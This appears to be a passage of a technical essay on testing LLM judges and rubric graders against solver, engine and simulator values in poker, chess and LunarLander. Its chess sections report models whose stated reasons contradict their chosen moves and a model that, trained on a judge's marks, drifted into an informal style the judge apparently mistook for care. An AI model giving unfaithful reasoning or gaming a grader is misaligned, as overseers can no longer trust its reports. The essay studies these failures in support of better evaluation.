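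The judge also had information that a grader would not usually get. Its instructions for heuristic reasoning and factual alignment included win probabilities from an external tool, and the factual alignment instructions also included both players' likely hands. This makes scoring factual alignment closer to checking against an answer key. The extra information also favours ToolPoker, whose traces quote the output of similar tools. Nobody has reported how well the same judge detects factual errors without that information.

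More numbers do not always help a language model, though. Wang and colleagues asked eight model configurations to predict how often a solver would take each action with a given hand, then measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. Adding numerical summaries of the solver's calculations increased the gap from 0.211 to 0.256. Adding a short rule that contrasted the hand with similar hands the solver plays differently reduced it to 0.100. The study tested prediction rather than grading, but it suggests that a grader may need both the solver's figures and an explanation of how they bear on the choice.

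### When principled reasoning gives the wrong action

The heuristic-reasoning criterion is based on the assumption that principles beat rules of thumb. In poker, a complete calculation does beat a rule of thumb, but agents rarely do one. Instead they pick a principle, which may be the wrong one for the hand.

Wang and colleagues describe a player with a ten and a nine when the first three shared cards are an eight, a six and a five. The opponent has raised. A model asked for a strategy correctly recognises that only a seven would complete a straight, judges the hand's prospects poor, and mostly folds. The solver never folds; it mixes calls and raises, partly because a seven can make the hand the best possible one. A simple calculation of immediate pot odds can favour folding because it ignores the later betting rounds. The judge's instructions list pot odds as a mark of principled reasoning,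 so a trace that used them to justify this fold could earn full marks.

*PokerSkill* provides evidence from the other direction by giving models rules of thumb for about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand, along with a budget for how much betting each hand can support. At each decision, a program selects the relevant rules, and the model chooses among the actions that remain. The rules cut the losses of three models by 49% to 61%. Reasoning such as "my budget allows one more call" is highly heuristic, yet the models lose less when they play this way than when they reason from general principles.

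The paper calls the underlying difficulty a "decision-binding problem". Models can explain pot odds or bluffing when asked, but during a hand several concepts apply at once and the model has to decide which matters most. A poker rubric should therefore give credit for choosing a consideration that fits the situation, not just for naming one.

### Removing luck from the results

Playing enough poker hands to average out the luck takes a lot of time and effort. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), the match that tested the poker program Libratus took 20 days and four professional players. Researchers now usually apply a correction called AIVAT, which removes much of the effect of luck without changing the average result.

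In a made-up example, a player's position is worth an estimated 40 chips before the last card. One card in five raises that to 100, and the rest lower it to 25, which averages to 40. If the good card arrives, AIVAT subtracts 60 from the player's final result, because the card was worth 60 chips more than expected. If another card arrives, it adds 15. The corrections average zero (0.2 × 60 = 0.8 × 15), so they cannot favour either player in the long run. Poor estimates of the 100 and 25 would not change this, but the corrections would remove less of the luck.

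AIVAT makes a similar correction for the random choices of a player whose strategy is known. It also replaces the hand this player held with an average over all the hands the player could have held after acting the same way. The original paper, *AIVAT* (2016), proves that the result is unbiased and reports that the standard deviation falls by a factor of three, so the same precision takes a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar reduction, 68%, in a test on a million games.

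Provost and colleagues show how much difference this makes. They had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The unit is big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. GPT-5.4 finished 29.05 ahead, which looks like a convincing win over a superhuman opponent. Averaging over the hands that the opponent could have held reduces the figure to 5.52. Lucky cards account for another 9.59 and lucky choices by the opponent for 13.77:

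5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84.

GPT-5.4 had in fact played a losing game. The same correction moved Claude Opus 4.6 from +20.94 to −20.35. GPT-5.4 was about 55 ahead of GPT-5.3 in raw chips, but slightly behind after the correction, by less than the margin of error. Results vary far more in no-limit games than in Leduc, so the 100-game matches are less misleading than this example might suggest. Even so, Dai and colleagues could have applied the same correction, since they knew how CFR+ plays.

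### How well models played in 2026

The corrected results give a reasonably clear picture of the first half of 2026. All of the agents below played GTO Wizard AI.

| Agent | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill's rules | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill's rules | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a model | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| Slumbot, winner of the 2018 computer championship | −19.4 |
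| Folding at every opportunity | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much if it had folded every hand. GPT-5.3 came less than three years later and lost to this opponent at a slightly lower rate than Slumbot, a specialised program, did. GPT-5.5 and the rules each scored −13.2 or worse alone, but together they lost less than half as much. Newer models may well play better.

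A single number also hides differences between models. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 no-limit tournaments with seven frontier models and rated them on nine scales. Four of the seven led on at least one scale. Letting the models keep a memory between hands helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude.

Some remaining errors are basic. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. In one case, it held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades. It correctly wrote that it needed "about 28% equity to call", but described the hand as "Q9s", poker shorthand for a queen and nine of the same suit. In all five suit errors they print, the second card is a spade. The prompt writes the nine of spades as "9s", so the models may be confusing the *s* for spades with the *s* for suited. A grader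 that receives the same notation could repeat the mistake and pass the trace.

The benchmark does not penalise mistakes in how often a model takes each action, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues still expect current models to be highly exploitable. GPT-5.3 re-raises before the first shared cards only with its best hands, so an alert opponent could fold whenever it does. Each of those re-raises is a good action, but never re-raising with weaker hands is a mistake.

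### Scoring each decision with a solver

AIVAT still gives only one number per model, while a test of a grader needs a value for each decision.

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides part of this comparison by checking models' actions against a solver's. It labels 11,000 poker situations with the action that a solver takes most often in each. GPT-4, the best model tested without extra training, chose that action 53.55% of the time. When models trained for the study played each other, those with higher scores won more, so the benchmark is a useful measure of playing strength.

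But the benchmark's labels are too coarse for testing a grader. Zhuang and colleagues kept situations where the solver takes one action more than half the time. If the solver bets 55% of the time and checks 45%, a model that checks gets no credit, although the two actions are worth the same. The benchmark also leaves out the value of each action, so its accuracy score cannot weight errors by regret.

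Accuracy can also reward a model for favoring one action regardless of the situation. In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju tested seven newer models on PokerBench. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate at 59.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B the least at 27%. But Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on situations where calling was correct, because it called almost indiscriminately. A grader biased toward calls would score very well on those items for the same reason. Sattiraju suggests scoring each decision by the expected value it loses instead of marking it right or wrong.

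Solvers estimate the value of every action, which makes it possible to calculate the value lost at each decision. Wang and colleagues train their own model partly on this loss, but they treat it as a local measure, not as exploitability. Comparing action frequencies can also mislead. In Kuhn poker, never calling with the queen is closer to the equilibrium frequency of one in three than always calling is, but it is more exploitable (0.167 against 0.111). Neither a small loss of value nor a small gap in frequencies guarantees that a strategy is hard to exploit.

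*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) also scores agents at every decision point in games with hidden information. A full test of a rubric grader would put the grader's marks alongside such scores, and Leduc is well suited to this. The solver would compute the value of each action at every decision point, assuming both players follow the equilibrium afterwards. Several agents would then write reasoning traces for the same decisions, and the grader would mark each trace without seeing the solver's figures, the opponent's card or the result of the game. Some traces would pair sound reasoning with a bad action, or unsound reasoning with a good one, as in the newsvendor test. A second run with the equity figures supplied would show how much of the judge's success depends on them.

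The test also needs to define how the opponent plays. An equilibrium standard penalises a player for folding a hand that equilibrium play always calls with, even when folding is obviously sensible because the opponent has not bluffed in 200 games. Either the instructions should specify an equilibrium opponent, as Provost and colleagues' prompt roughly does, or the reference values should be based on the opponent strategy that the evidence supports.

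To test policies, the researcher would have each agent face every decision many times, estimate its action frequencies, and compute its exploitability exactly. The grader would then read all the traces for each decision together and give them one mark. In Kuhn poker, twenty traces that each give a sensible reason for folding the queen should get a low mark, because the agent should have called in about seven of them.

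## Chess: judging the explanation apart from the move

Chess has no chance or hidden information, so the information set is essentially the position, and under perfect play every move leads to a win, a draw or a loss. Results still involve some luck, because a bad move does no harm if the opponent misses the reply that exploits it. Chess engines (programs that search ahead and evaluate the positions they reach) play far better than any person and can estimate the value of every legal move.

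Researchers can value a move with an engine, score a model's written explanation separately, and check whether that score adds any information beyond the move itself.

### From centipawns to win probability

Engines traditionally measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the evaluation after the best move minus the evaluation after the move played, both from the mover's side, so it is regret measured in centipawns. The chess website Lichess explains that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but makes almost no difference in a game that is already won or lost.

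Lichess therefore converts an evaluation of c centipawns into a win probability:

win probability = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)).

Suppose the best move keeps the game level, while the move played leaves the player 300 centipawns behind. At c = 0 the formula gives 100% / 2 = 50%. At c = −300 it gives 100% / (1 + 3.018) = 24.9%. The move has cost 25.1 percentage points. The same centipawn loss costs much less when the player is far ahead:

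| Evaluation after best move | Evaluation after move played | Win probability | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | 50.0% → 24.9% | 25.1 |
| +800 | +500 | 95.0% → 86.3% | 8.7 |
| +1,500 | +1,200 | 99.6% → 98.8% | 0.8 |

Converting an engine's evaluation into an expected score depends on the reference policy, meaning who is assumed to play the rest of the game. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, scales its evaluations so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning, and zero means a nearly certain draw. If almost all the other games at +100 are draws, and a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is about 75%. Lichess's formula, which is based on games between people, gives 59% for the same advantage.

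### Strong moves and poor explanations

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to play chess in two stages. The model first learned to imitate examples. One set consisted mainly of positions with only the best move. Another consisted mainly of positions with the best line of play for both sides, four to six turns long, and the resulting change in evaluation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to chess questions, regardless of what the model wrote before them.

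A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, read 400 reasoning traces from each version and scored them from 1 to 10 on efficacy, efficiency and faithfulness (whether the answer agrees with the trace). The instructions deliberately left out factual accuracy. A separate check measured how many of the moves mentioned in the traces were legal.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Legal answers | Average rank of legal answers (1 = best) | Legal moves among those mentioned | Judge's score |
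|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chess training | 8% | 0.56 | 12% | 6.3 |
| Best moves, before reinforcement learning | 55% | 0.62 | 48% | 5.0 |
| Best moves, after | 98% | 0.82 | 83% | 2.2 |
| Best lines, before | 52% | 0.60 | 48% | 4.9 |
| Best lines, after | 93% | 0.75 | 88% | 5.1 |

The worst player in the table got the highest score and the best player the lowest. Without chess training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.3 even though 88% of the moves in its traces were illegal, because the instructions included no penalty for invented moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues warn about this.

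The score of 2.2 is easier to defend. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on best moves often gave reasons unrelated to its answer. In one trace, the reasoning is about moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, but the answer is a pawn move, b2 to b3. The judge gave it 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this version could find good moves without being able to explain them. The version trained on lines of play kept its score.

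The judge's scores *before* reinforcement learning did predict how well the final models performed, as did their chess results and the share of mentioned moves that were legal. This is only weak evidence that better explanations go with better decisions, because the comparison covers about a dozen versions with scores from 4.2 to 5.1. The three highest-scoring versions also had at least four times as much training data as the others in the first stage and twice as much in the second, so the amount of training could explain much of the relationship.

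Two of the researchers also scored some traces. Their marks for faithfulness correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.43, and their marks for efficacy at only 0.41 and 0.24. Judging whether the reasoning was good takes some knowledge of chess, while anyone can check whether an answer contradicts the text above it.

### Whether the reasons affect the move

Agreement between a trace and a move is a limited kind of faithfulness. A model could choose a move first and then write a matching justification, and a judge that reads only the trace would give it a full score. A trace is faithful in a stronger sense if the written reasons helped produce the move. Few people test this. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only five of their 84 groups of chess studies evaluated faithfulness at all.

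In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on models trained by a method they call verifiable process supervision. The model first learns to list candidate moves in a fixed format and state facts about each, including captures, checks, a win probability and a likely continuation. Reinforcement learning then rewards every claim that agrees with the rules or the engine, as well as the move. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with a reward for the move alone.

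The positions came from chess puzzles, in which any departure from the best line significantly worsens the player's position. Rewarding only the move raised the share of best moves found by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the share of positions in which it chose the move it had rated most likely to win fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. With rewards for the individual claims, the same model found the best move in 54.5% of positions and chose its own top-rated move in 98.5%. Some of the fall may come from missing win probabilities rather than contradictory ones, because an answer that omits them also fails the consistency check.

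Kim and colleagues then altered the traces and recorded how often the final move changed. When they changed the order of the win probabilities, the model rewarded for claims switched moves in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model rewarded only for moves. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%. The stated reasons therefore had more influence on the first model's choices. A rubric grader cannot discover this by reading the trace, because the test requires editing the trace and running the agent again.

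### Explanations of equally good moves

To compare explanations separately from move quality, Kim and colleagues matched versions of each model that found the best move about equally often. One version was trained with rewards for claims, and the other with move rewards alone and no prior practice in the fixed format. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored the traces from 1 to 5, using an engine summary that listed the top five moves and compared the analysed move with the best.

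| | Qwen3-8B, moves only | Qwen3-8B, claims too | R1-Llama-8B, moves only | R1-Llama-8B, claims too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 50.7% | 50.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Relevance | 2.50 | 2.86 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| Completeness | 2.30 | 3.24 | 1.86 | 3.32 |
| Clarity | 2.43 | 3.75 | 1.99 | 3.39 |
| Fluency | 3.10 | 3.83 | 3.16 | 3.73 |

The scores clearly measure something other than how often the model finds the best move, but it is less clear that they measure sound reasoning. The clarity instructions count centipawn evaluations and win rates as concrete evidence, and the fixed format trains the model to state these. The instructions for relevance and completeness also tell the judge not to assess whether such numbers are accurate, so a made-up win rate of 82% can score as well as a correct one. Relevance scores, which depend on giving reasons specific to the position, rose by only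 0.36 and 0.59, while clarity scores rose by 1.32 and 1.40.

One person scored 50 of the traces and ranked them much as Claude did, with correlations from 0.69 for completeness to 0.89 for relevance. This suggests that Claude applied the instructions as a person would, but the instructions would lead any scorer to favor the fixed format. The consistency figures and the edited traces are better evidence that the training improved the reasoning.

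### Calling a bad move bad

A simpler test is whether an explanation recognises a bad move. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a position and a move, and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. GPT-5.4 classified each explanation's overall view of the move as good, bad or inconclusive. For the reference labels, the researchers counted a move as good if it lost at most 10 points of win probability, an inaccuracy if it lost up to 20, a mistake if it lost up to 30, and a blunder if it lost more.

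They left out the 60 inaccuracies among their 325 positions, because people often disagree with the engine about such moves, sometimes for sound practical reasons. (By these thresholds, the 25.1-point loss in the worked example is only a mistake, although Lichess calls it a major blunder. The cutoffs may have been designed for a scale from −1 to 1, on which 0.3 corresponds to 15 percentage points. If so, the labels are more lenient than Lichess's.)

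Of the 265 remaining moves, 224 were good and 41 were bad. A writer who never criticised a move would be right 84.5% of the time, so Hebbar and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of criticised moves that were bad with the share of bad moves that were criticised. A writer who never criticises scores zero. Some models wrote with access to chess tools, including an engine, and some without. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the chance column shows how many bad moves the same number of random criticisms would catch.

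| Model | Moves called bad | Bad moves caught, out of 41 | Expected by chance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 5 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 9 | 6.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91 | 27 | 14.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 43 | 41 | 6.7 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 45 | 40 | 7.0 | 93.0 |

A correct verdict on a move is a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at judging moves without tools but caught every bad move with them, yet its explanations hardly changed. Hebbar and colleagues had lists of the ideas that expert commentators considered important in 125 positions. GPT-5.4 mentioned 44.6% of these ideas without tools and 44.0% with them, although Claude improved from 45.3% to 58.3%.

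### Showing the grader the engine's verdict

A grader built on GPT-5.4 would presumably be no better at recognising a bad move unaided, which is the main argument for showing it the engine's evaluation. Some criteria even require this. For example, a grader needs the best alternative to judge whether an agent overlooked it.

However, knowing the verdict doesn't enable a grader to check the facts. An evaluation of −300, for example, doesn't show whether there is a bishop on b4. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier judge that received engine analysis and a human commentary on the same move. They found that in 264 of 500 machine-written commentaries, at least half of the checkable claims were false. The judge still gave 39.8% of these 264 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, and 25.0% at least 4 for completeness. Kim and colleagues adapted their scoring from the same judge, though they gave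 it a fuller engine summary.

Tools that answer specific questions help more. Hebbar and colleagues tested their judge on 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as false. It missed 21% of them with tools and 48% without. Even with tools, the judge can misinterpret a correct answer. One commentary claimed that White could not prevent the knight move Nb4. The judge found that Nb4 was still legal after several White replies, which supports the claim, but it marked the claim as false.

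The argument against showing the grader the engine's verdict is that it affects the reasoning score. Kim and colleagues' instructions reserve relevance scores of 4 and 5 for traces that include the engine's top move. If a study compared those scores with the engine's values, some of the agreement would come from the instructions. Matching the versions by accuracy reduces this problem in their comparison, but an ordinary test of a grader doesn't include such matching. The grader may also score the reasoning more generously when told that the move was good, much as Baron and Hershey's subjects rated decisions more favorably when told that the patient had survived.

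A compromise is to give the grader facts about the board but withhold evaluations of the moves. Some of Hebbar and colleagues' tools give legal moves, attacked squares or the position after a sequence of moves, while others return the engine's evaluations and preferred moves. A grader could mark information and reasoning using only the board tools, and a separate call could mark alternatives using the engine's preferred moves. Nobody has tested this division, since the comparison above removed all the tools at once.

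A researcher could measure the leak directly by giving the grader a false verdict, where the trace stays the same but the summary is changed to list a different move as best. The mark for whether the chosen move follows from the stated reasons should stay the same, though the mark for alternatives might reasonably change.

### Scoring reasoning without checking facts

There is a good case for scoring reasoning separately from factual accuracy. An argument can be valid but start from a false premise, like the newsvendor answer that used the wrong cost, and separate scores show where it went wrong. Programs can also check many facts more reliably than a judge. A fact check alone would have missed the main fault in the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on best moves. During reinforcement learning, the share of its mentioned moves that were legal rose from 48% to 83%, but its reasons stopped matching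 its answers.

The reasoning score can mislead when used on its own. In poker, factual alignment matched the chip results better than the score for principled reasoning, and in chess the fact-free score ranked a model that could barely make a legal move above every trained version. Optimising a judge's scores can cause further problems. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini's marks for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency as part of the reward. The model began to think out loud in an informal style, which the judge may have mistaken for care. GPT-4o gave its traces 2.25 overall, compared with 2.71 for traces from a model trained with no reward for reasoning.

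*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) scores playing strength, the accuracy of the predicted continuation and the quality of the prose separately. The researchers' model, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2,697, close to a typical grandmaster's, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2,071. QUEEN also predicted slightly more continuations without a mistake (68.8% to 65.1% on tactical puzzles). But QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5 for conceptual coherence, which covers the correct use of ideas such as forks and pins, while Sol scored 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute QUEEN's low score to invented patterns that survived repeated training on the model's own explanations. Sol was also the judge, so the size of the gap may partly reflect a preference for its own style.

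Separate marks still have to combine into a total if the rubric is to rank decisions. Treating the share of legal moves mentioned as a fact mark out of 10 shows what this does to the Qwen2.5-7B scores:

| Version | Facts | Reasoning | Average | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chess training | 1.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Best moves, after reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Best lines, after reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 5.1 |

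Both ways of combining the marks move the untrained model from first place to last. They also rank the version trained on lines of play above the version trained on best moves, even though the latter plays better. A trace that discusses the king and rooks and then moves a pawn should get a low total, although a comparison with engine values would count this ranking as the grader's error.

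## A simulated lander: model judges measured against true returns

The judges in the poker and chess studies mostly scored each trace on its own. A judge can also compare two pieces of work or rank a whole group, and Hao Yu's *Ordinal Credit Assignment* measures how much this choice matters. Yu's judges assessed flights in LunarLander, a small simulator in which a spacecraft descends towards a pad between two flags. At each step, the agent fires the main engine or one of two side engines, or does nothing.

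Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists the rewards. The agent gains points for moving closer to the pad, slowing down, levelling out and touching the ground with each leg. It loses 0.3 points for every step the main engine fires and 0.03 for every step a side engine fires. A run ends with −100 points for crashing or leaving the screen, or +100 for coming to rest. Otherwise, it stops after 1,000 steps. The return from any moment is the sum of the rewards from then to the end of the run, and it provides a standard for checking a judge.

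### Scoring, comparing and ranking

Yu took flights from five stages of a policy and chose 279 checkpoints in them. For each flight still in progress at a checkpoint, a program described what happened from then on: how long the flight lasted, how it ended, how often each engine fired, and where the lander was at several moments. The program left out the rewards. It produced 2,046 descriptions, about seven per checkpoint, which made 6,792 pairs.

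Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the descriptions with minimal reasoning. Under their instructions, the goal was to land gently and upright on the pad using little fuel, and the ideal outcome was to come to rest there. The judges used three formats: scoring each description from 0 to 10, comparing two descriptions with the option of answering "SAME", and ranking all the descriptions from a checkpoint with ties allowed. They made each comparison and ranking twice, with the descriptions in a different order each time. The table gives their pairwise accuracy against the true returns, counting ties as half.

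| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The judges compared only 823 of the pairs directly. On those pairs, comparing was more accurate than scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.3 to 11.2) and 9.9 points for Flash (6.2 to 13.6). Ranking was about as accurate as comparing and took far fewer calls. Ranking seven descriptions takes one call, scoring them takes seven, and comparing every pair takes 21, not counting any repeats in a second order.

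The stronger judge was slightly better than the weaker one at ranking but slightly worse at scoring, because its scores bunched at the extremes. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, together almost half of the total. Two landings that both get a 9 may differ in speed, fuel and position, but the scores don't show which was better. When Flash had to rank the same descriptions, it tied only 2.7% of pairs. Yu had predicted that a stronger judge would narrow the gap between ranking and scoring, but the gap widened.

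Ties do not explain the whole gap. If half of Flash's pairs were ties, each counted as 50%, then an overall accuracy of 55.3% means Flash ordered the other half correctly about 61% of the time. That is still below its 65.7% accuracy from ranking, even though pairs with different scores should be easier on average.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a larger effect with answers to chat prompts. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, its scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while its direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Its accuracy was 60.5% with scores and 80.6% with direct comparisons. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. GPT-5's direct comparisons were right on 78.5% of these pairs, so it could often tell apart answers that it had scored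 equally.

Comparing answers has drawbacks too. In a stricter test by Landesberg that accounted for the tokens used, judges that compared every pair among four answers did worse than judges that scored each answer. Judges can also pick a winner when two answers barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 deliberately close pairs of answers 50 times each. The models' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet they kept picking winners, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. Allowing ties and judging each pair in both orders, as Yu did, therefore seems worth the extra calls.

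A rubric grader gives several marks, so its totals may tie less often than a single score from 0 to 10. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found fewer ties in all eight settings when judges rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. A test of a decision-quality rubric could have the grader both score and rank the traces on each criterion, because low accuracy from scores alone might come from the scoring format rather than the grader's judgement.

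### Accuracy on close and clear pairs

All three formats were near chance when the true returns were close, but comparing or ranking was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when the returns clearly differed. Yu had preregistered a prediction of near-perfect accuracy on large gaps, but the judges made more mistakes than that.

Whether errors on close pairs matter depends on what the scores are for. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that such errors do little harm to an overall ranking, because they mostly swap neighbours and average out over many comparisons. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell on widely separated pairs produced much worse rankings than those whose errors fell on close ones. They also tested six real models on two collections of texts, checking how often a verdict stayed the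 same when the two texts swapped places. This consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90 for widely separated pairs but only 0.25 for close pairs, although there were just 12 data points.

An accuracy figure also depends on which pairs the researcher includes. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the share of pairs that the same judge's scores ordered correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, excluding ties. Comparisons between studies therefore need caution. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), four image-judging models ordered robot runs by true progress with 61% to 65% accuracy. This is close to the lander result, but nobody knows whether the pairs were equally hard.

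A study of decision graders should therefore report accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps in regret. In the newsvendor problem, a seller loses almost nothing by following a grader that does no better than chance at choosing between orders of 220 and 225, but a grader that does no better than chance between 75 and 225 is useless when stock is expensive.

### When the written goal leaves something out

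Some of the judges' apparent errors came from differences between the written goal and the reward. Both judges ranked pairs correctly almost every time when one flight crashed and the other did not, but they agreed with the reward in only 62% to 66% of pairs when one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time.

In 76% of the flights that ran out of time, the lander was already standing on both legs at zero velocity. It missed the 100-point bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The simulator awards the bonus only when its physics engine classes the lander as asleep, meaning that it has stopped moving and nothing is disturbing it. The instructions asked for the lander to come to rest on the pad but did not mention this rule, so a judge could reasonably treat a lander standing still as a success.

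Yu concludes that the measured accuracy understates how good the judges were. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is unknown because 76% is a share of the timeouts, not of the disagreements. An earlier set of descriptions wrongly called these landers "still flying", and correcting the phrase made no measurable difference to accuracy. If the judges' preference depended mainly on recognizing that the lander had landed, one might expect the correction to change accuracy, unless the judges had already inferred the landing from the positions and speeds.

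The reward also differs from the written goal in other ways. Yu's returns discount each reward by 1% per step of delay, so a 100-point landing bonus 400 steps away counts for 100 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 1.8 points. The simulator also rewards progress towards the pad. Before discounting, a lander that starts the stretch 0.5 units from the pad earns 50 points for covering that distance, while one that starts 0.1 units away earns 10, even if both land perfectly.

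| Feature of the flight | Written goal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on the pad with an engine firing | Looks like a success that wastes some fuel | No landing bonus |
| At rest away from the pad | Falls short of the ideal | Full landing bonus |
| Starting the stretch far from the pad | No extra credit | More points for the approach |
| Landing 400 steps later | Counts in full | Bonus counts for 1.8 points |

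Writing a reward that matches a goal is hard even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set LunarLander's eight reward weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of flights. Some saw a running measure of how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences. Without ties, this measure is the share of pairs on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 90% agreement gives 0.8. Agents trained on rewards from practitioners who saw the measure landed on the pad in 63% of flights, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other practitioners' rewards.

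The same measure could help in a test of graders. Before the test, a few people would rank the two decisions in each pair using only the written goal, and the researcher would compare their choices with the reference values. Low agreement would mean that the goal needs rewriting before anyone blames the grader. For the lander, the researcher could add to the goal that a landing counts only once the engines are off, then run the same pairs again. Any disagreement that disappeared would have come from the instructions. Yu's whole comparison of formats cost less than $12, so repeating it would be cheap.

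### Calibration on the wrong pairs

Yu then used a judge to train a policy on LunarLeft, a version of the task in which the lander had to finish on the left half of the pad. The hand-written reward did not include this requirement. Every 20 steps, Flash-Lite ranked descriptions of the flights still in progress, and training made the actions in higher-ranked flights more likely.

The judge passed its check before training, choosing the left landing in 98% of pairs when shown one landing on the left and one on the right. In the first pilot, however, the lander crashed in every episode of all five training runs.

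The calibration had tested pairs of successful landings, but a policy that has just begun to learn rarely lands. Almost all the early pairs compared two crashes, and the judge had to identify which came closer to a landing. The descriptions did not include speed or leg contact, so the judge could not distinguish a near landing from a full-speed crash.

Yu added the missing details and did five more training runs. The table compares both pilots with a policy trained on the hand-written reward and with one trained on comparisons that a program made from the true objective, also every 20 steps.

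| Source of the training signal | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left, excluding crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True comparisons | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

With the judge's comparisons, the policy learned to finish on the left in all five runs, but far fewer flights landed than with true comparisons. The other 43% of flights ran out of time. Some of these landers may have been standing on the pad with an engine firing, which the judge was unlikely to penalize.

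Yu links the remaining gap to near ties. On crashes whose returns differed by less than 5 points, the judge was right 53% of the time with either set of descriptions. But another experiment, in which Yu trained policies on true comparisons with about a quarter of the labels flipped, suggests that errors on clear pairs also mattered. Flipping labels on near ties barely changed the final return, from 262 to 258, while flipping them at random cut it to 70. In the LunarLeft pilot, the judge still got 22% of the clearly different crash pairs wrong, down from 26% with the first descriptions. The two experiments differ in several ways, so this does not settle which errors caused the gap.

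More evidence can also help a judge compare pairs that look alike. *VARP* (2025) tested judges on pairs of robot runs that ended in nearly identical positions. Accuracy was 68% when the judge was given only the final image and 84% when it was also given a sketch of the robot's path. An evaluator who finds that a grader performs at chance on close pairs should therefore check whether it was given the necessary facts.

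Frequent failures early in training are a problem for scores as well. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, note that judges often produce spurious preferences between two similar failures. They used absolute ratings instead, but found that "bad" ratings dominated early training and made learning unstable. After they balanced the ratings in each training batch and made the method less sensitive to wrong labels, it outperformed earlier methods based on judges' comparisons. This is a good reason not to assume that training on comparisons is always better.

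Calibration could easily be misleading for decision graders in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator checks a newsvendor grader on expert answers and obvious blunders, then uses it on a weak agent that orders 210 one day and 250 the next when the best order is 75. Both orders are terrible, but the regret is 364.5 for the first and 612.5 for the second. A grader that gives both traces a 1 doesn't help improve the agent, however well it separates experts from beginners. The calibration set should include traces from weak, middling and strong agents, with enough pairs in which both decisions are poor.

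### From judging flights to judging decisions

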